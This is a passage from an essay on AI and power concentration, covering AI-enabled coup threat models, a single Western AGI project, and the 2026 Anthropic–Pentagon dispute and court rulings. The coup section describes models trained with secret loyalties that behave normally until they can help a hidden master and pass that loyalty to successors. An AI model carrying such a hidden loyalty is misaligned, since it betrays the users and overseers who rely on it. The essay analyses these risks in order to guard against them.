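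Hassabis and Manyika wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Their case for democratic leadership therefore seems to have helped justify removing a limit on what a democratic government could buy from Google. Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and dropping the pledge did not mean that it was building a weapon.

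### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme form of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that a would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Legislators got inside and voted to lift martial law within hours.

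Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI replaces most of these people and the plot needs only 20, the chance rises to 82%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could remove the need for cooperation:

1. A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. A head of state might do this openly, by insisting that military AI follow his orders even when they are illegal.
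2. Someone builds a secret loyalty into a model. An executive or engineer could train it to behave normally until it has a chance to help its hidden master. If AI systems then build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
3. A few people keep the best AI to themselves. They could use the equivalent of a huge skilled workforce to plan, hack and design weapons, while everyone who might stop them has much weaker systems.

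Exclusive access and secret loyalties can work together. A company's leaders might use their exclusive access to hide a loyalty in models that the army later buys. Solving misalignment wouldn't prevent this, because a model with a secret loyalty does what whoever planted the loyalty wants.

The argument concerns AI more capable and more widely used than today's, and no country has enough robots to replace its army. Surveillance needs far fewer machines, and Amodei fears that a powerful AI could read all of a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. AI could also make misuse harder. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if developers could reliably train military AI to refuse illegal orders, the whole army would refuse a plotter's orders.

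### Whether a large national lead helps

A country with a large lead over China has time to build protections against a coup, and would find it harder to justify skipping them as an emergency measure. But some ways of gaining that lead concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western AI development into a single project. The merger might increase the American lead by pooling computing power. It would also remove the rivals most able to detect a secret loyalty in the project's AI systems, and tie the project more closely to the government. Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

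The risk of a coup depends mainly on how far the leading project is ahead of everyone else, including other Americans. Three American companies that are level with each other and a year ahead of China can check one another, but if one company is a year ahead of everyone, its leaders have a year of exclusive access to the most advanced AI. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the president moves the country towards the second situation by making rival companies hand over much of their compute to OpenBrain. American companies would also move towards it if they pooled their compute to match a Chinese merger.

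A large national lead also makes a successful coup worse. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can defend against AI-controlled drones and cyberattacks. People living under an American dictator wouldn't have such AI, and if the national lead were large enough, neither would any foreign government that wanted to help them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the American government fought over who should limit the government's use of AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the terms of the Pentagon's use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District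 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. As an example, he wrote in his January essay that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. A promise to use AI only lawfully wouldn't prevent that.

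Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

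Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgment that professional troops show every day. The next day, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Some agencies stopped using Claude that day.

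Hegseth made the government's democratic argument when he wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. It is uncomfortable for a company to decide which lawful policies an elected government may carry out. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

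Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, so they protected Americans only if the Pentagon complied.

The Pentagon also said it feared that Anthropic might hide "backdoors" in its models. This is the secret loyalty problem from the government's side, and officials are right to worry about it in general, but they had no evidence that Anthropic would do it. They later backed away from the charge and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

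Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, but she said the Pentagon could choose another vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two-judge majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk.

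On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. But the cases are about how the government may treat a company that refuses, so they don't settle whether the government may use someone else's AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

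### What restrains an American winner

Defenders of American leadership can accept that a democracy might misuse AI and still argue that American leadership is much safer than Chinese leadership. An American president faces elections, independent courts, state governments and a free press. American companies compete for customers, and their employees can resign and talk to reporters. Many of these people and institutions can expose abuses of AI, and some can reverse them. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's courts and press and allows no opposition party to replace it.

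The Anthropic dispute supports this reply. The company publicly defied the president, sued his administration and won a major ruling. The judge read officials' emails and published what she found. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview. In China, by contrast, when the billionaire Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in October 2020, they halted his company's record share offering within days, and he largely disappeared from public view for about three months.

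This is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim, that an American lead is safer than a Chinese one. For the strong form to hold, these restraints must also work against a government or company with far more powerful AI, and the dispute showed some of their limits.

Courts are slow, and they defer to the government in emergencies. Anthropic won a preliminary ruling in March, but Judge Lin's full decision came six months after Trump's order, which is longer than some estimates of the American lead. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. It was reluctant to interfere with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according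 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning would give officials more freedom to decide what to do about AI when it is less well understood.

Competition between AI companies stops any one of them from having the best AI to itself, but it also lets the government replace a company that says no. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, and apologised after it leaked.

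Elections and the press depend on people finding out what the government is doing. They often find out from an official, a soldier or an engineer who objects, and AI could replace many of those people.

### Countries without a vote

American democracy offers much less protection to most of the world. People in Brazil or India can't vote out an American president, and the US Constitution does little for foreigners abroad. Anthropic's surveillance exception covered only Americans, and its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

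Friendly democracies can't be sure the United States will treat them equally either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 allies nearly free access to advanced AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, but those countries had seen how easily Washington could restrict their access to AI chips. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant powers and giant technology companies.

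Many governments would rather have a say in the rules for AI than choose which country leads. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Chinese open-weight models give these governments another way to hedge, since nobody can switch off a model they have already downloaded. Taiwan and Japan have more reason to want America to lead because they have more to fear from Beijing.

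If AI improves very quickly, the winner's goodwill could matter more than any of this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world and shares power only if it chooses to. Other countries would have no way to enforce an American promise to be generous, even though such a promise is better than a Chinese threat.

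### How racing affects the safeguards

The reply depends on specific safeguards, and a race puts pressure on most of them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a race could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies with comparable models | Exclusive access | The government merges them to beat China |
| Outside inspection of models | Secret loyalties | Companies shut outsiders out to stop leaks |
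| Soldiers or AI systems that refuse illegal orders | A takeover by force | The military adopts obedient AI before anyone tests it properly |
| Surveillance laws written for AI | Legal abuse | Lawmakers put off limits that might slow agencies down |
| Courts willing to overrule officials | Retaliation and illegal orders | Judges defer because officials declare an emergency |

Some of these effects are already visible. Hegseth's January 2026 military AI strategy, which ordered the "any lawful use" terms, had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment are another example, though they were aimed at competitors in general, not only Chinese ones.

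Competition with China can help in some ways. Stronger security against Chinese spies should also make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model, if that security also applies to the company's executives. And if China did gain a decisive lead, American courts and elections might not protect Americans for long.

The damage therefore depends on how the United States tries to stay ahead. Export controls and better protection of model weights can increase its lead without concentrating power among fewer Americans. Merging the leading companies, punishing those that refuse government demands, or rushing obedient AI into the armed forces would weaken the restraints that make an American victory preferable to a Chinese one.
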